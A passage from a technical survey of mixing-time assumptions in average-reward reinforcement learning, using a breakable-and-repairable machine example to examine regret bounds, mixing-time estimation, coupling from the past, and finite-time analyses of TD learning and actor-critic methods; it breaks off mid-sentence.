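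Uniform mixing is still a standard starting assumption. In their survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) assume a single $t_{\text{mix}}$ for all policies when they introduce the average reward, and justify this as a guarantee that the long-run average converges. In a finite process, however, the average reward of any fixed policy converges without this assumption, even if its chain is periodic or has several recurrent classes. Uniform mixing adds a rate of convergence and makes the gain independent of the starting state.

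## 2015 to 2022: slow and unknown mixing near irreversible states

Uniform mixing assumes a single finite bound on the mixing times of all policies. The theorems hold however large this bound is, so they cover environments that are almost irreversible. As accidents and repairs both become rarer, case A, the repairable machine, approaches case C, where breakdown is avoidable but permanent. The theorems apply up to this limit, but their constants grow without bound.

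### What a rare repair costs

If $q = c$, a broken machine is as likely to return to work in any step as a carefully used one is to break. By the two-state formulas, the carefully used machine works half the time, the second eigenvalue of its transition matrix is $1-c-q = 1-2c$, and the mixing time is about $0.35/c$ steps.

Fast use breaks the machine with probability $p = 0.01$, so the machine works for a share $q/(p+q)$ of the time. The mismatch is the ratio between the working shares under careful and fast use:

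$$\frac{1/2}{q/(p+q)} = \frac{p+q}{2q}.$$

| $c = q$ | Mixing time, careful use | Working share, fast use | Mismatch | Steps before the MDP-OOMD bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 347 | 9.1% | 5.5 | $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 0.0001 (case A) | 3,466 | 0.99% | 50.5 | $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 0.00001 | 34,658 | 0.10% | 500.5 | $2.1 \times 10^{18}$ |

The last column uses the regret bound for MDP-OOMD, $\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}^3\,\rho\,k\,T}$, without its constants and logarithms. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* defines $t_{\text{mix}}$ more strictly, which gives 6,931 steps in the middle row. There $\rho$, which adds up the mismatch over both states, is 51. With two actions, the bound is $\sqrt{3.4 \times 10^{13}\,T}$, which is larger than $T$ until $T = 3.4 \times 10^{13}$. The best gain is 0.4, so a learner that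 earns nothing has a regret of $0.4T$. Every learner therefore satisfies the bound until about $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ steps, by which time a carefully used machine would have broken about ten billion times.

When repairs become ten times rarer, the mixing time and the mismatch each grow about tenfold, and the number of steps grows by a factor of nearly $10^4$. Under the regret lower bound of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, which is proportional to the square root of the time to repair, the number of steps grows only tenfold. Most of the growth in the table may therefore come from the proof. MDP-OOMD also takes the mixing time as an input, which an operator who has seen few breakdowns cannot supply.

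### Losing repairs, or losing accidents as well

If $c$ and $q$ differ and their sum is below 1, the distance from the worse start after $t$ steps is

$$\frac{\max(c,q)}{c+q}\,(1-c-q)^t.$$

The fraction in front lies between ½ and 1, so the mixing time is between about $\ln 2/(c+q)$ and $\ln 4/(c+q)$. It can go to infinity only if $c$ and $q$ both go to 0.

As the repair probability $q$ falls to zero while accidents remain possible, the mixing time levels off. With $c = 0.0001$, lowering $q$ from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raises the mixing time from 3,466 to 11,736 steps, and at $q = 0$, which is case B, it reaches only 13,863. A machine that can never be repaired therefore has a mixing time only four times that of one that returns to work after 10,000 steps. By contrast, the hitting time of MDP-OOMD, $(p+q)/q$, rises from 101 to 1,001 to infinity over the same three values of $q$.

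In *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (2021), Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues assume that every policy is aperiodic and has a single recurrent class. They mention a common remedy for environments that do not mix, which is to add a tiny $\varepsilon$ to all transition probabilities and rescale. Citing Dimitri Bertsekas, they note that this makes any problem satisfy the assumption. They write that it changes each policy's gain by an amount of order $\varepsilon$.

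In case B this is true, although the constant is large, since the gain of careful use rises from 0 to about $8{,}000\,\varepsilon$. In case C it is false, because the change makes accidents and repairs equally likely. Careful use then has a gain of 0.4 from both states, instead of 0.8 from one and 0 from the other, even for $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$. The rows of the table are essentially case C after this remedy, with decreasing $\varepsilon$. The assumption holds in every row, but no row has a gain close to that of the original problem.

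### Bottlenecks

Larger chains have the same difficulty wherever two groups of states exchange little probability. For a set $R$ of states, let $\Phi(R)$ be the probability that a chain in its stationary regime leaves $R$ at the next step, given that it is in $R$. Its inverse is the average length of a visit to $R$. The smallest $\Phi(R)$ over all sets that hold at most half of the stationary probability is the chain's conductance, $\Phi_*$, and a standard result is that

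$$t_{\text{mix}} \ge \frac{1}{4\Phi_*}.$$

The proof starts the chain from the stationary distribution restricted to $R$. Every state then has at most $1/\mu(R)$ times its stationary probability, where $\mu(R)$ is the stationary probability of $R$, and each step of the chain preserves this bound. At most $\Phi(R)$ of the probability can therefore leave $R$ in any one step, so at least $1 - t\,\Phi(R)$ is still in $R$ after $t$ steps. The stationary distribution puts at most ½ in $R$, so the total variation distance is at least $\tfrac12 - t\,\Phi(R)$, which cannot drop to ¼ before step $1/(4\Phi(R))$.

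In case A under careful use, the chain spends half its time in each state and $\Phi_* = 0.0001$. The bound is 2,500 steps, and the actual mixing time is 3,466. If only repairs become rarer, the chain spends more than half its time in the broken state, which then no longer counts toward $\Phi_*$. Only the working state counts, and the chain still leaves it with probability 0.0001, so $\Phi_*$ does not change. This is why a trap that every run enters slows mixing greatly only if the chain is also slow to enter it.

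A chain is reversible if the long-run flow from any state to another equals the flow back. Only bottlenecks and periodicity make such chains mix slowly. The gap between 1 and the second-largest eigenvalue lies between $\Phi_*^2/2$ and $2\Phi_*$. A careful machine with $c = q$ has a gap of $2c$, which is the upper end of this range.

A lower bound based on a single bottleneck can understate the mixing time. *Mixing time bounds via bottleneck sequences* (2016) instead considers how many bottlenecks can be lined up in a row and how strong they are. Suppose a chain moves through $m$ equal rooms in a row, entering each neighbouring room with probability $\varepsilon$ per step. The worst single cut, in the middle, gives a lower bound of order $m/\varepsilon$, but a random walk takes on the order of $m^2/\varepsilon$ steps to spread across all the rooms.

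### Mixing times that grow with the task

Riemer and colleagues apply these ideas to continual learning, in which an agent faces many tasks over its lifetime. They treat the tasks as regions of one large decision process. If a task takes up at most half of the agent's time and each visit lasts $\tau$ steps on average, the conductance bound gives a mixing time of at least $\tau/4$.

Their main theorem concerns families of processes that grow while some region keeps an interior, meaning states from which the agent cannot leave the region in one step. They conclude that slow mixing raises the unavoidable regret by at least some power of the number of states. They call this slow mixing a "polynomial mixing time", which can mislead because probabilists usually count polynomial growth as fast mixing, in contrast to exponential growth. The theorem's condition, as worded in the main text, also seems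 too weak. In a random walk on a well-connected network where each node has three neighbours, a large region can have many interior nodes, yet the mixing time may grow only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. The argument is convincing where visits to a region get longer as the problem grows.

Riemer and colleagues also use the inequality $2\,t_{\text{mix}} \ge D$, which is false when $D$ is the largest expected time to get from one state to another, as they define it. A machine that breaks with probability 0.0001 at each step, and returns to work with probability 0.5 once broken, mixes in two steps but takes 10,000 steps on average to break. The inequality does hold if $D$ is the smallest number of moves between the two states that are farthest apart. Even a very short mixing time therefore does not imply that a learner will soon have seen every state.

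Their experiments measure how long a run has to be before its average reward is reliable. They took publicly available trained policies for seven Atari games and five bodies from the MuJoCo physics simulator, and switched at random between the tasks every $\tau$ steps. They chose starting points along a long run and recorded how many steps the running average from each point took to settle within a tolerance of the long-run average. They call this the ε-return mixing time. Unlike Kearns and Singh, they use rewards from single runs, so the random order of the tasks also affects the result, and they average over starting points instead of taking the worst.

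With seven games and $\tau = 10{,}000$, playing each game once takes 70,000 steps. Shorter runs were long enough only at tolerances above 30%. At a tolerance of 10%, the measured time grew linearly with the number of tasks, from two to six, and with $\tau$, from 1,000 to 30,000 steps. Extrapolating to a common benchmark with six games and 50 million steps per game, they estimate about 5 billion steps for a 10% error and 15 billion for 5%. The benchmark's $\tau$ is over 1,600 times the largest they tried, so these estimates rest on a long extrapolation.

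In a separate test, an agent had 10,000 training steps to learn to reach goals in a $10 \times 10 \times 10$ grid, with the goal changing every $\tau$ steps. It learned almost perfectly with a single goal, but did little better than random movement with many goals and a large $\tau$. At $\tau = 10{,}000$ the agent sees only one goal during training, so its poor performance reflects training too short to include the other goals, which no algorithm could entirely overcome.

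Riemer and colleagues suggest computing the stationary distribution instead of waiting for it. If the learner has estimated the transition probabilities, it can solve a system of linear equations for the long-run share of time each policy spends in each state, however slowly the chain mixes. This worked well on small grid worlds. With 16 rooms visited in a cycle, two such methods had regrets of 0.062 and 0.070 per step after 100,000 steps, compared with 0.124 to 0.243 for four standard methods. But the results are only accurate if the estimates are. In case A under careful use, estimating the repair probability as 0.0002 instead of 0.0001 raises the computed working share from one half to two thirds, and a learner that has never seen a repair might estimate that probability as zero.

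### Estimating the mixing time from one run

A learner that does not know its mixing time could try to estimate it. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first procedure that computes a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single run without using any unknown property of the chain. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017) extended the work under the same title. Both versions assume that the chain is reversible, which is true of every irreducible two-state chain.

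They estimate the spectral gap $\gamma_*$, which is 1 minus the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue other than the leading 1. The mixing time lies between about $0.69\,(1/\gamma_* - 1)$ and $(1/\gamma_*)\ln(4/\pi_*)$, where $\pi_*$ is the smallest stationary probability of any state. The simplest estimator counts the transitions between each pair of states, builds a symmetric matrix from the counts, and computes its eigenvalues. It is guaranteed to estimate a small gap to within a constant factor after around $1/(\pi_*\gamma_*^3)$ steps, which is $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ steps for case A under careful use.

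The refined version uses only every $a$-th state of the run. Skipping steps makes the gap larger and so easier to measure. The estimator doubles $a$ until the estimated gap exceeds 0.31, then converts the result back to single steps. For the careful machine, this should happen at $a = 2{,}048$, where the gap is 0.34 instead of 0.0002. The refined estimator needs only about $1/(\pi_*\gamma_*)$ steps, ignoring logarithms. In a two-state chain whose switching probabilities sum to at most 1, $\pi_*\gamma_*$ equals the smaller of the two probabilities. The required run is therefore about as long as the average wait for the rarer event, which is 10,000 steps in case A under both careful and fast use.

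These guarantees contain $\gamma_*$ and $\pi_*$, so a user who knows neither cannot tell when the run is long enough. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by estimating each row of the transition matrix separately. The error in a row depends on how often the run has visited that row's state, which the user can count, and not on how fast the chain mixes. They then compute the stationary distribution and the gap of the estimated matrix and bound how far the row errors could have shifted them, which gives an interval for each. The intervals shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the length $n$ of the run, and the user can stop when they are narrow enough.

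More states make the problem harder even if none of them is rare. Suppose a chain has 100 states and at each step moves to a random other state with probability 0.01. If it were about half as likely to leave one unknown state, the gap would halve. This possibility can't be ruled out before the chain has visited every state, which takes about 51,000 steps on average. Hsu and colleagues use this construction to derive a lower bound of order $d\log d/\gamma_*$ steps for $d$ states.

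### Runs without an accident

The lower bound for two states uses a pair of chains that behave identically in the common state and differ only in how quickly they return from the rare one. If the chance of entering the rare state is $\bar\pi$ per step, a run of at most $1/(4\bar\pi)$ steps usually ends before reaching it, so any estimator will misjudge the gap by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8 on one of the two chains.

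Both of those chains mix quickly, but near a trap the error has no limit. Suppose a procedure observes a carefully used machine for $n$ steps, sees no breakdown, and reports that the mixing time is at most $U$. On a machine with $c = q$ so small that its mixing time exceeds $U$ and a breakdown within $n$ steps is very unlikely, the procedure will almost certainly see the same unbroken run and wrongly report the same limit. A procedure that is right 95% of the time on every machine therefore cannot give any upper limit after an unbroken run, however long the run is.

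More data of this kind do not help. After $n$ steps without a breakdown, the operator can say with 95% confidence that $c$ is below about $3/n$. But an upper limit on the mixing time requires a *lower* limit on $c+q$, and a run without a breakdown gives no lower limit on $c$ or $q$. The interval of Hsu and colleagues handles this correctly, because its width is unlimited if the run never visited some state. This works only for states the user listed in advance, so a trap that nobody thought of is missing from the matrix.

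If the machine first breaks at step $N$, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that $c$ is at least $0.051/N$ and the mixing time is at most about $27N$. For a machine that broke at step 10,000, the limit is about 270,000 steps. This limit holds even if the machine never works again. In case B, the operator therefore cannot certify that the chain mixes until the machine has broken permanently.

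Knowledge from outside the run can help with part of this. Suppose an engineer knows that any possible accident has a probability of at least 0.0001 per step. Then about 30,000 careful steps without a breakdown establish, with 95% confidence, that careful use is safe. This is more useful to the operator than a mixing time, but it leaves the repair probability unknown and covers only careful use. Uniform mixing is a claim about every policy, including those the learner has avoided because they looked dangerous.

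### Learning without a bound on the mixing time

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning*, also decided against estimating the mixing time. They report that for chains that need not be reversible, the best method they knew of, by Wolfer and Kontorovich, needs a number of samples that grows with at least the cube of the mixing time. For the careful machine, that is around $10^{11}$ samples or more. The estimate would also cover only one policy, whereas the theorems need the maximum mixing time over all policies. Zahavy and colleagues note that the algorithm of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer achieves low regret without a bound on the diameter, but a learner that has to stop and return a nearly optimal policy needs such a bound to know when to stop.

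Instead they use coupling from the past, which Propp and Wilson published in 1996. It draws a state exactly from the stationary distribution without knowing how fast the chain mixes. If the chain had started infinitely long ago, its state at time 0 would have the stationary distribution. To find that state, the method runs one simulation from every state at time $-1$, then at $-2$, and so on, reusing the random moves already drawn for the later steps. Once all simulations end in the same state at time 0, the infinitely old chain must also be in that state, because it passed through one of the starting states.

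Running the simulations forward until they first meet would be simpler but gives the wrong distribution. In the paper's two-state example, two simulations can meet only in the left state, so this method always returns that state, although the chain spends a third of its time in the right one. Zahavy and colleagues also tried guessing the mixing time on this chain. A guess of 4 steps left a visible bias in the estimated average reward. A guess of 30 steps made the bias much smaller but wasted most of the simulation.

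The method takes on the order of $|S|\,t_{\text{mix}}$ steps for a chain with $|S|$ states. After one mixing time (under the paper's definition, which requires a distance of 1/8), the state distributions of two independent simulations differ by at most ¼, so the simulations are in the same state with probability at least $1/(2|S|)$. They therefore meet within $2|S|$ mixing times on average. Two careful machines in case A, one working and one broken, meet in about 5,000 steps.

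Zahavy and colleagues use this to estimate policy gradients without bias. They draw a state from the stationary distribution and start two trajectories there, one with the action under test and the other with an action that the current policy picks. Both then follow the policy until they meet. The difference between their total rewards estimates how much better or worse the tested action is. Suppose that in case A the policy is careful use and the tested action is one fast step. In about 99 of 100 trials, neither machine breaks and the estimate is +0.2. In the remaining one, the trajectories take around 5,000 steps to meet and the estimate is about −4,000 on average. The mean of about −39 is correct, but a learner that averages 100 trials has a 37% chance of seeing no breakdown and judging fast use to be better.

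The guarantees also assume a generative model, which lets the learner study accidents without causing them. Hsu and colleagues point out that a generative model also makes mixing efficiently testable. Finally, the guarantees assume that every policy's chain is irreducible and aperiodic. In case C under careful use, simulations started from a working machine and a broken machine never meet, so coupling from the past runs forever. After a million steps without a meeting, a user could conclude that $c+q$ is probably below 0.000003, but would still not know whether the simulations are slow to meet or never will.

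## 2018 to 2026: geometric mixing in temporal-difference and actor-critic learning

Zahavy and colleagues estimate an action's value by running two trajectories until they meet. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, uses a single trajectory and corrects its estimates after every step. It works without a simulator and without knowing the mixing time, but proofs of how quickly its estimates become accurate use the mixing time.

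### Learning values one step at a time

TD learning estimates the discounted return $V(s)$ of a fixed policy from each state. With too many states for a table, it approximates $V(s)$ by $V_\theta(s) = \phi(s)^\top\theta$, where $\phi(s)$ is a fixed vector of features, of length at most 1, and $\theta$ is a vector of weights. The simplest version, TD(0), observes a state $s_t$, a reward $r_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$, and updates

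$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, g_t(\theta_t), \qquad g_t(\theta) = \big(r_t + \gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1})^\top\theta - \phi(s_t)^\top\theta\big)\,\phi(s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The bracket compares the old prediction for $s_t$ with the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for $s_{t+1}$. Since that second prediction also depends on $\theta$, the update is not a gradient step on any fixed error function, and standard optimisation theory does not apply directly.

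The data are also correlated. An example is careful use in case A, the repairable machine, with $\gamma = 0.99$, one feature per state and $\alpha = 0.1$. The true values are 79.2 for a working machine and 0.8 for a broken one. While the machine works, every update pulls the working-state estimate towards $0.8/0.01 = 80$, the value of a machine that never breaks, which it reaches within a few thousand steps. A breakdown then lowers the estimate by 7 or 8 in a single update, and it stays there until the machine works again, 10,000 steps later on average. The estimates therefore depend on whether the machine is in a working or a broken period, and the next observation probably comes from the same period. If observations were drawn independently from the stationary distribution, the current estimates would contain no information about the next observation.

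Tsitsiklis and Van Roy settled in 1997 where TD learning ends up. Let $D$ weight each state by its stationary probability $\mu(s)$, so that $\|V\|_D^2 = \sum_s \mu(s)V(s)^2$. They showed that one step of Bellman's equation, followed by projection onto the functions that the features can express, shrinks distances in this norm by a factor of at least $\gamma$. With suitably decreasing step sizes, the weights therefore converge to a single limit $\theta^*$, and

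$$\|V_{\theta^*} - V\|_D \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\;\min_\theta \|V_\theta - V\|_D.$$

The result does not show how fast TD learning converges. Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018) report in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* that the amount of data TD learning needs was still largely an open question twenty years later. Most finite-time analyses assumed independent samples, and a 2015 attempt to avoid that assumption contained serious errors.

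### Looking back τ steps

The proof of Bhandari and colleagues starts from the average update $\bar g(\theta)$, the expected value of $g_t(\theta)$ when $s_t$ has the stationary distribution. It always points towards the limit:

$$(\theta^*-\theta)^\top \bar g(\theta) \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,\|V_{\theta^*}-V_\theta\|_D^2 \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,\omega\,\|\theta^*-\theta\|^2.$$

Here $\omega$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma = \sum_s \mu(s)\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top$, the covariance matrix of the features under the stationary distribution. For the first inequality, let $\xi$ and $\xi'$ be the prediction errors $V_{\theta^*}-V_\theta$ at two successive states. The left side equals $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\xi\xi']$, and $\mathbb{E}[\xi\xi']$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$ because $\xi$ and $\xi'$ have the same distribution in the stationary regime.

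If the samples were independent, the actual update would equal $\bar g(\theta_t)$ on average, and the usual analysis of noisy gradient descent would finish the proof. In a single run, $\theta_t$ depends on the recent states and so does the next observation. The quantity to control is

$$\zeta_t(\theta) = \big(g_t(\theta)-\bar g(\theta)\big)^\top(\theta-\theta^*),$$

whose expectation is 0 for any fixed $\theta$ but not for $\theta_t$. Bhandari and colleagues assume uniform ergodicity in the form of geometric mixing: from every start, the total variation distance to $\mu$ after $t$ steps is at most $m\rho^t$, with $\rho < 1$. They then argue as follows.

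1. Replace $\theta_t$ by the weights from $\tau$ steps earlier. If no update is longer than $G$, the weights have moved by at most $\alpha\tau G$ since then, and $\zeta_t$ changes by at most $6G^2\alpha\tau$.
2. The old weights influence the new observation only through the state $\tau$ steps ago, and the chain has nearly forgotten that state. The expectation of $\zeta_t(\theta_{t-\tau})$ is therefore at most $4G^2 m\rho^\tau$.
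3. Choose $\tau$ as the first time at which $m\rho^\tau \le \alpha$. This is about $\ln(m/\alpha)/\ln(1/\rho)$, so it grows only with the logarithm of the step size. The expected error is then at most $G^2(4+6\tau)\alpha$.

The error enters the recursion for $\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2$ with a factor $2\alpha$, next to the ordinary noise term $\alpha^2G^2$. Together they come to $\alpha^2G^2(9+12\tau)$, so correlation acts like extra noise, larger by a factor of order $\tau$. After $T$ steps with a small constant step size,

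$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_T-\theta^*\|^2 \le e^{-2\alpha(1-\gamma)\omega T}\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2 + \frac{\alpha\,G^2(9+12\tau)}{2(1-\gamma)\omega}.$$

Bhandari and colleagues interpret the factor to mean that about $\tau$ successive observations carry as much information as one independent sample. They also prove a rate of order $1/T$, up to logarithms, for decreasing step sizes. For careful use in case A, starting from zero weights and with $G = 161$, this bound guarantees a mean-square prediction error of 1 after about $8 \times 10^{16}$ steps, compared with about $2 \times 10^9$ under their bound for independent samples. In the first of these step counts, $\tau$ is about 165,000, and the bound multiplies it by 24.

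### With and without a projection

The first step of the argument needs a limit on the length of the updates. Bhandari and colleagues get it by changing the algorithm, which scales $\theta$ back to length $R$ whenever it grows longer. Then $G = r_{\max} + 2R$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The radius must be at least the length of $\theta^*$, which the learner does not know. The safe choice in the paper is

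$$R = \frac{2r_{\max}}{\sqrt{\omega}\,(1-\gamma)^{3/2}},$$

which is about 2,800 for the careful machine, although $\theta^*$ has length 79. That choice multiplies $G^2$ by more than a thousand, and it requires knowledge of $\omega$. Bhandari and colleagues themselves regard the projection mainly as a tool for a clean analysis.

Srikant and Ying (2019) removed the projection in *Finite-Time Error Bounds For Linear Stochastic Approximation and TD Learning*, using a method from control theory. They track a Lyapunov function, a measure of the distance from equilibrium that tends to fall, and bound its average drift. According to Mitra (2024), in *A Simple Finite-Time Analysis of TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, these were the first finite-time bounds for this setting without a projection. The key lemma bounds how far the weights move over the last $\tau$ steps by a multiple of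 $\alpha\tau$ times their current size, instead of $\alpha\tau$ times a fixed $G$.

Mitra proves boundedness by induction. Suppose the mean-square error has stayed below some $B$ up to step $t$. Looking back $\tau$ steps shows that correlation adds at most a multiple of $\alpha^2\tau B$ to the next error, while the pull towards $\theta^*$ removes about $2\alpha\omega(1-\gamma)B$. If $\alpha$ is small enough, more error is removed than added, so the bound also holds at step $t+1$. Without looking back, the added error would be of order $\alpha$, the same as the amount removed, and the induction would fail. During the first $\tau$ steps, when looking back that far is impossible, the small step size keeps the weights from moving far.

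The price is the condition

$$\alpha \le \frac{\omega(1-\gamma)}{C\tau}, \qquad C \ge 8,$$

which requires the user to know the mixing time. For the careful machine it limits $\alpha$ to about $7 \times 10^{-9}$, and the initial error then needs around $3 \times 10^{10}$ steps to shrink by a factor of $e$. Mitra notes that every finite-time analysis he knows of without projection needs a step size of this kind, whereas the projected version does not. The two approaches thus demand different prior knowledge: a radius in one, a mixing time in the other.

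Averaging the weights over time does not remove the need for small steps. Bhandari and colleagues cite a simple 1996 example by Györfi and Walk in which correlated noise makes the averaged weights converge to the wrong limit for any constant step size $\alpha$. Mitra cites recent work in which this bias is of order $\alpha$ for TD learning.

### The value of a state that the run has left

The bounds that use $\omega$ hold only if it is positive, so $\Sigma$ must have full rank. Bhandari and colleagues present this as a matter of removing redundant features. That is correct for an irreducible chain, where every state has positive stationary probability and linearly independent features therefore always give a positive $\omega$. With one feature per state, $\omega$ is the smallest stationary probability, which in case A is 0.5 under careful use and 0.0099 under fast use.

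Transient states break this connection. In case B, where breakdown is certain and permanent, a carefully used machine satisfies the geometric mixing condition with $m = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9999$. But the stationary distribution sits entirely on the broken state, so

$$\Sigma = \phi(\text{broken})\,\phi(\text{broken})^\top,$$

which has rank 1 at most. Two features, however chosen, cannot have a covariance of full rank. With one feature per state, TD learning updates the estimate for the working state only until the breakdown. Under careful use with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, that estimate typically freezes at about 72, compared with a true value of 79.2. Under fast use, a machine that breaks on its hundredth step leaves an estimate of 8.6, when the true value is 50.3. Running the algorithm for longer changes neither number.

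Using a single feature that is nonzero on the broken state restores full rank but gives a worse result. A broken machine has value 0, so the weight converges to 0, and so does the prediction for a working machine. The 1997 error bound still holds because its norm gives the working state no weight.

Bhandari and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the run starts in the stationary distribution. They explain that this is only for convenience, since one can apply the analysis once the chain is close to stationarity. In case B, the analysis would then begin only after the machine has broken.

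### A critic for a policy that keeps changing

TD learning evaluates one policy. Actor-critic algorithms use it to improve the policy as well: the critic estimates values by TD learning, and the actor adjusts the policy parameters $\theta$ in the direction that the critic's estimates favour. In the average-reward version that Suttle, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Exponentially Fast Mixing in Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe, a third estimate $\eta$ tracks the gain. After each step, the algorithm computes

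$$\delta = r - \eta + \phi(s')^\top w - \phi(s)^\top w,$$

where $w$ holds the critic's weights. The critic moves $w$ along $\delta\,\phi(s)$, and the actor moves $\theta$ along $\delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than predicted.

The look-back argument is harder to apply here because the policy has been changing during the last $\tau$ steps, so the data do not come from one fixed chain. A standard remedy is to compare the actual run with a hypothetical one that keeps the policy from $\tau$ steps ago. The influence of the hypothetical run's starting state decays at that fixed policy's mixing rate. Suppose each update changes the action probabilities in any state by at most $\beta$ in total variation. After $k$ updates the two runs use transition probabilities that differ by at most $k\beta$, so after $\tau$ steps their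 state distributions differ by at most about $\beta\tau^2/2$. With $\tau = 100{,}000$, a plausible figure for case A, keeping this bound below 0.05 requires $\beta$ to be below $10^{-11}$.

The frozen policy may be any policy the actor passes through, and nobody knows these policies in advance, so the proofs assume that one geometric bound, $\zeta\rho^t$, holds for every $\theta$.

Suttle and colleagues find this assumption in all the earlier actor-critic analyses they compare, and add that the best step sizes depend on $\zeta$ and $\rho$, which are usually unknown. Their comparison includes average-reward results by Qiu and colleagues (2021), Wu and colleagues (2020), Xu and colleagues (2020), and Chen and Zhao (2022). The table gives the number of samples needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$, omitting logarithmic factors.

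| Analysis | Data for the actor | Samples | Uniform rate assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | independent | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | yes |
| Wu and colleagues | one run | $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ | yes |
| Xu and colleagues | one run | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | yes |
| Chen and Zhao | one run | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | yes |
| Suttle and colleagues | one run | $t_{\text{mix}}^2\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ | no |

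Wu and colleagues use two timescales. The actor's step sizes shrink faster than the critic's, so the critic can nearly converge for each policy, but this slows the actor down. Chen and Zhao analyse the single-timescale version, in which both step sizes shrink at the same rate. This removes the extra factor of $\varepsilon^{-0.5}$ from the sample complexity but does not relax the mixing condition.

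In case C, where breakdown is avoidable but permanent, no single pair of $\zeta$ and $\rho$ works for all the policies an actor may reach. If the actor uses a working machine fast with probability $x$, the mixing time is about $139/x$ steps, which grows without limit as the actor approaches careful use, the optimal policy. The gradient of the gain is also 0 for every $x > 0$, so it does not move the actor toward careful use.

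### Rollouts of random length

To make the step sizes independent of the mixing time, Suttle and colleagues replace single observations by a multi-level Monte Carlo estimate, following work by Dorfman and Levy (2022) on optimisation with correlated data. Before each update, their algorithm MAC (multi-level actor-critic) draws a random number $J$, which equals $j$ with probability $2^{-j}$, and follows the current policy for $2^J$ steps. Let $h^j$ be the average of the first $2^j$ update directions. The estimate is

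$$h^0 + 2^J\big(h^J - h^{J-1}\big),$$

or just $h^0$ if $2^J$ exceeds a cap $T_{\max}$. Actor, critic and reward tracker all use estimates of this form.

The factor $2^J$ cancels the probability $2^{-J}$ in the expectation, so the differences add up and all the intermediate averages drop out:

$$\mathbb{E}[h^0] + \sum_{j=1}^{j_{\max}} 2^{-j}\,2^{j}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h^j-h^{j-1}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h^{j_{\max}}\big].$$

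The estimate therefore has the same bias as an average over the longest permitted rollout, but each level adds only $2^{-j} \times 2^j = 1$ step to the expected length. If the algorithm stops after one step whenever $J$ is too large, a cap of about a million steps requires about 20 steps per update on average, and a cap of about a trillion requires about 40. A user can set the cap far above any plausible mixing time without estimating the mixing time. *Towards Global Optimality for Practical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this property to drop the assumption, required by earlier work on global convergence, that the mixing time is known.

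The mixing time reappears in the variance. An average of $2^j$ correlated samples has a variance of order $t_{\text{mix}}/2^j$. Level $j$ occurs with probability $2^{-j}$ and multiplies the squared difference by $2^{2j}$, so every level adds about $t_{\text{mix}}$ to the second moment. Suttle and colleagues handle the noise with AdaGrad, which shrinks the step size according to the size of past gradients, but their sample count still contains $t_{\text{mix}}^2$.

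For the careful machine in case A, a rollout as long as the average time to a breakdown needs $J \ge 14$, which happens on average in one update out of 8,192. The algorithm then multiplies the rollout's contribution by at least 16,384. Nearly all the other updates come from rollouts without a breakdown or a repair, so learning depends on rare, very large corrections. Suttle and colleagues report that MAC beats a plain actor-critic on sparse-reward problems, in what they call proof-of-concept experiments.

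MAC's analysis still requires a finite mixing time, and any chain with a finite mixing time converges geometrically, so the paper's claim to go beyond exponentially fast mixing needs qualifying. In a finite process, slow mixing means a $\rho$ close to 1. MAC removes the need to *know* the rate, and its $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the largest mixing time among the policies the actor visits. In case A, counting only the visited policies makes no difference if the actor does well, since careful use is both the best policy and the slowest to mix.

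### Critics in processes with transient states

Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach*, point out that the multi-level methods still assume ergodicity. Nearly all actor-critic proofs also assume that the critic's matrix

$$M_\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(s)\,(\phi(s)-\phi(s'))^\top\big]$$

is positive definite for every policy, with $s$ drawn from the stationary distribution and $s'$ the state after it. This plays the part that $(1-\gamma)\omega$ plays under discounting. For any vector $x$, stationarity gives

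$$x^\top M_\theta\, x = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s)^\top x-\phi(s')^\top x)^2\big],$$

half the average squared change of a prediction in one step. A chain that rarely moves between two groups of states gives a very small value, so slow mixing enters these bounds a second time, through a constant that looks like a property of the features. For the careful machine in case A, with one feature per state and constant shifts of all values left out, the smallest value $\lambda$ is 0.0001.

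Under any policy, the only predictions that never change in an irreducible process are constant across all states, and suitable features exclude them. Ganesh and Aggarwal show that with transient states, the set of directions that $M_\theta$ maps to zero depends on which states are transient, and therefore on the policy. No choice of features can then guarantee that $M_\theta$ is positive definite. In case B, $M_\theta$ is 0 for any features because a broken machine never changes state.

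Their algorithm NAC-B (natural actor-critic with batching) requires only that every policy have a single recurrent class, and it allows periodic chains. It averages over batches of about $\sqrt{T}$ steps, and two expected times replace the mixing rate. $C_{\text{hit}}$ is the longest expected time to enter the recurrent class. $C_{\text{tar}}$ is the expected time to get from a recurrent state to one drawn from the stationary distribution. With $C = C_{\text{hit}} + C_{\text{tar}}$, they prove

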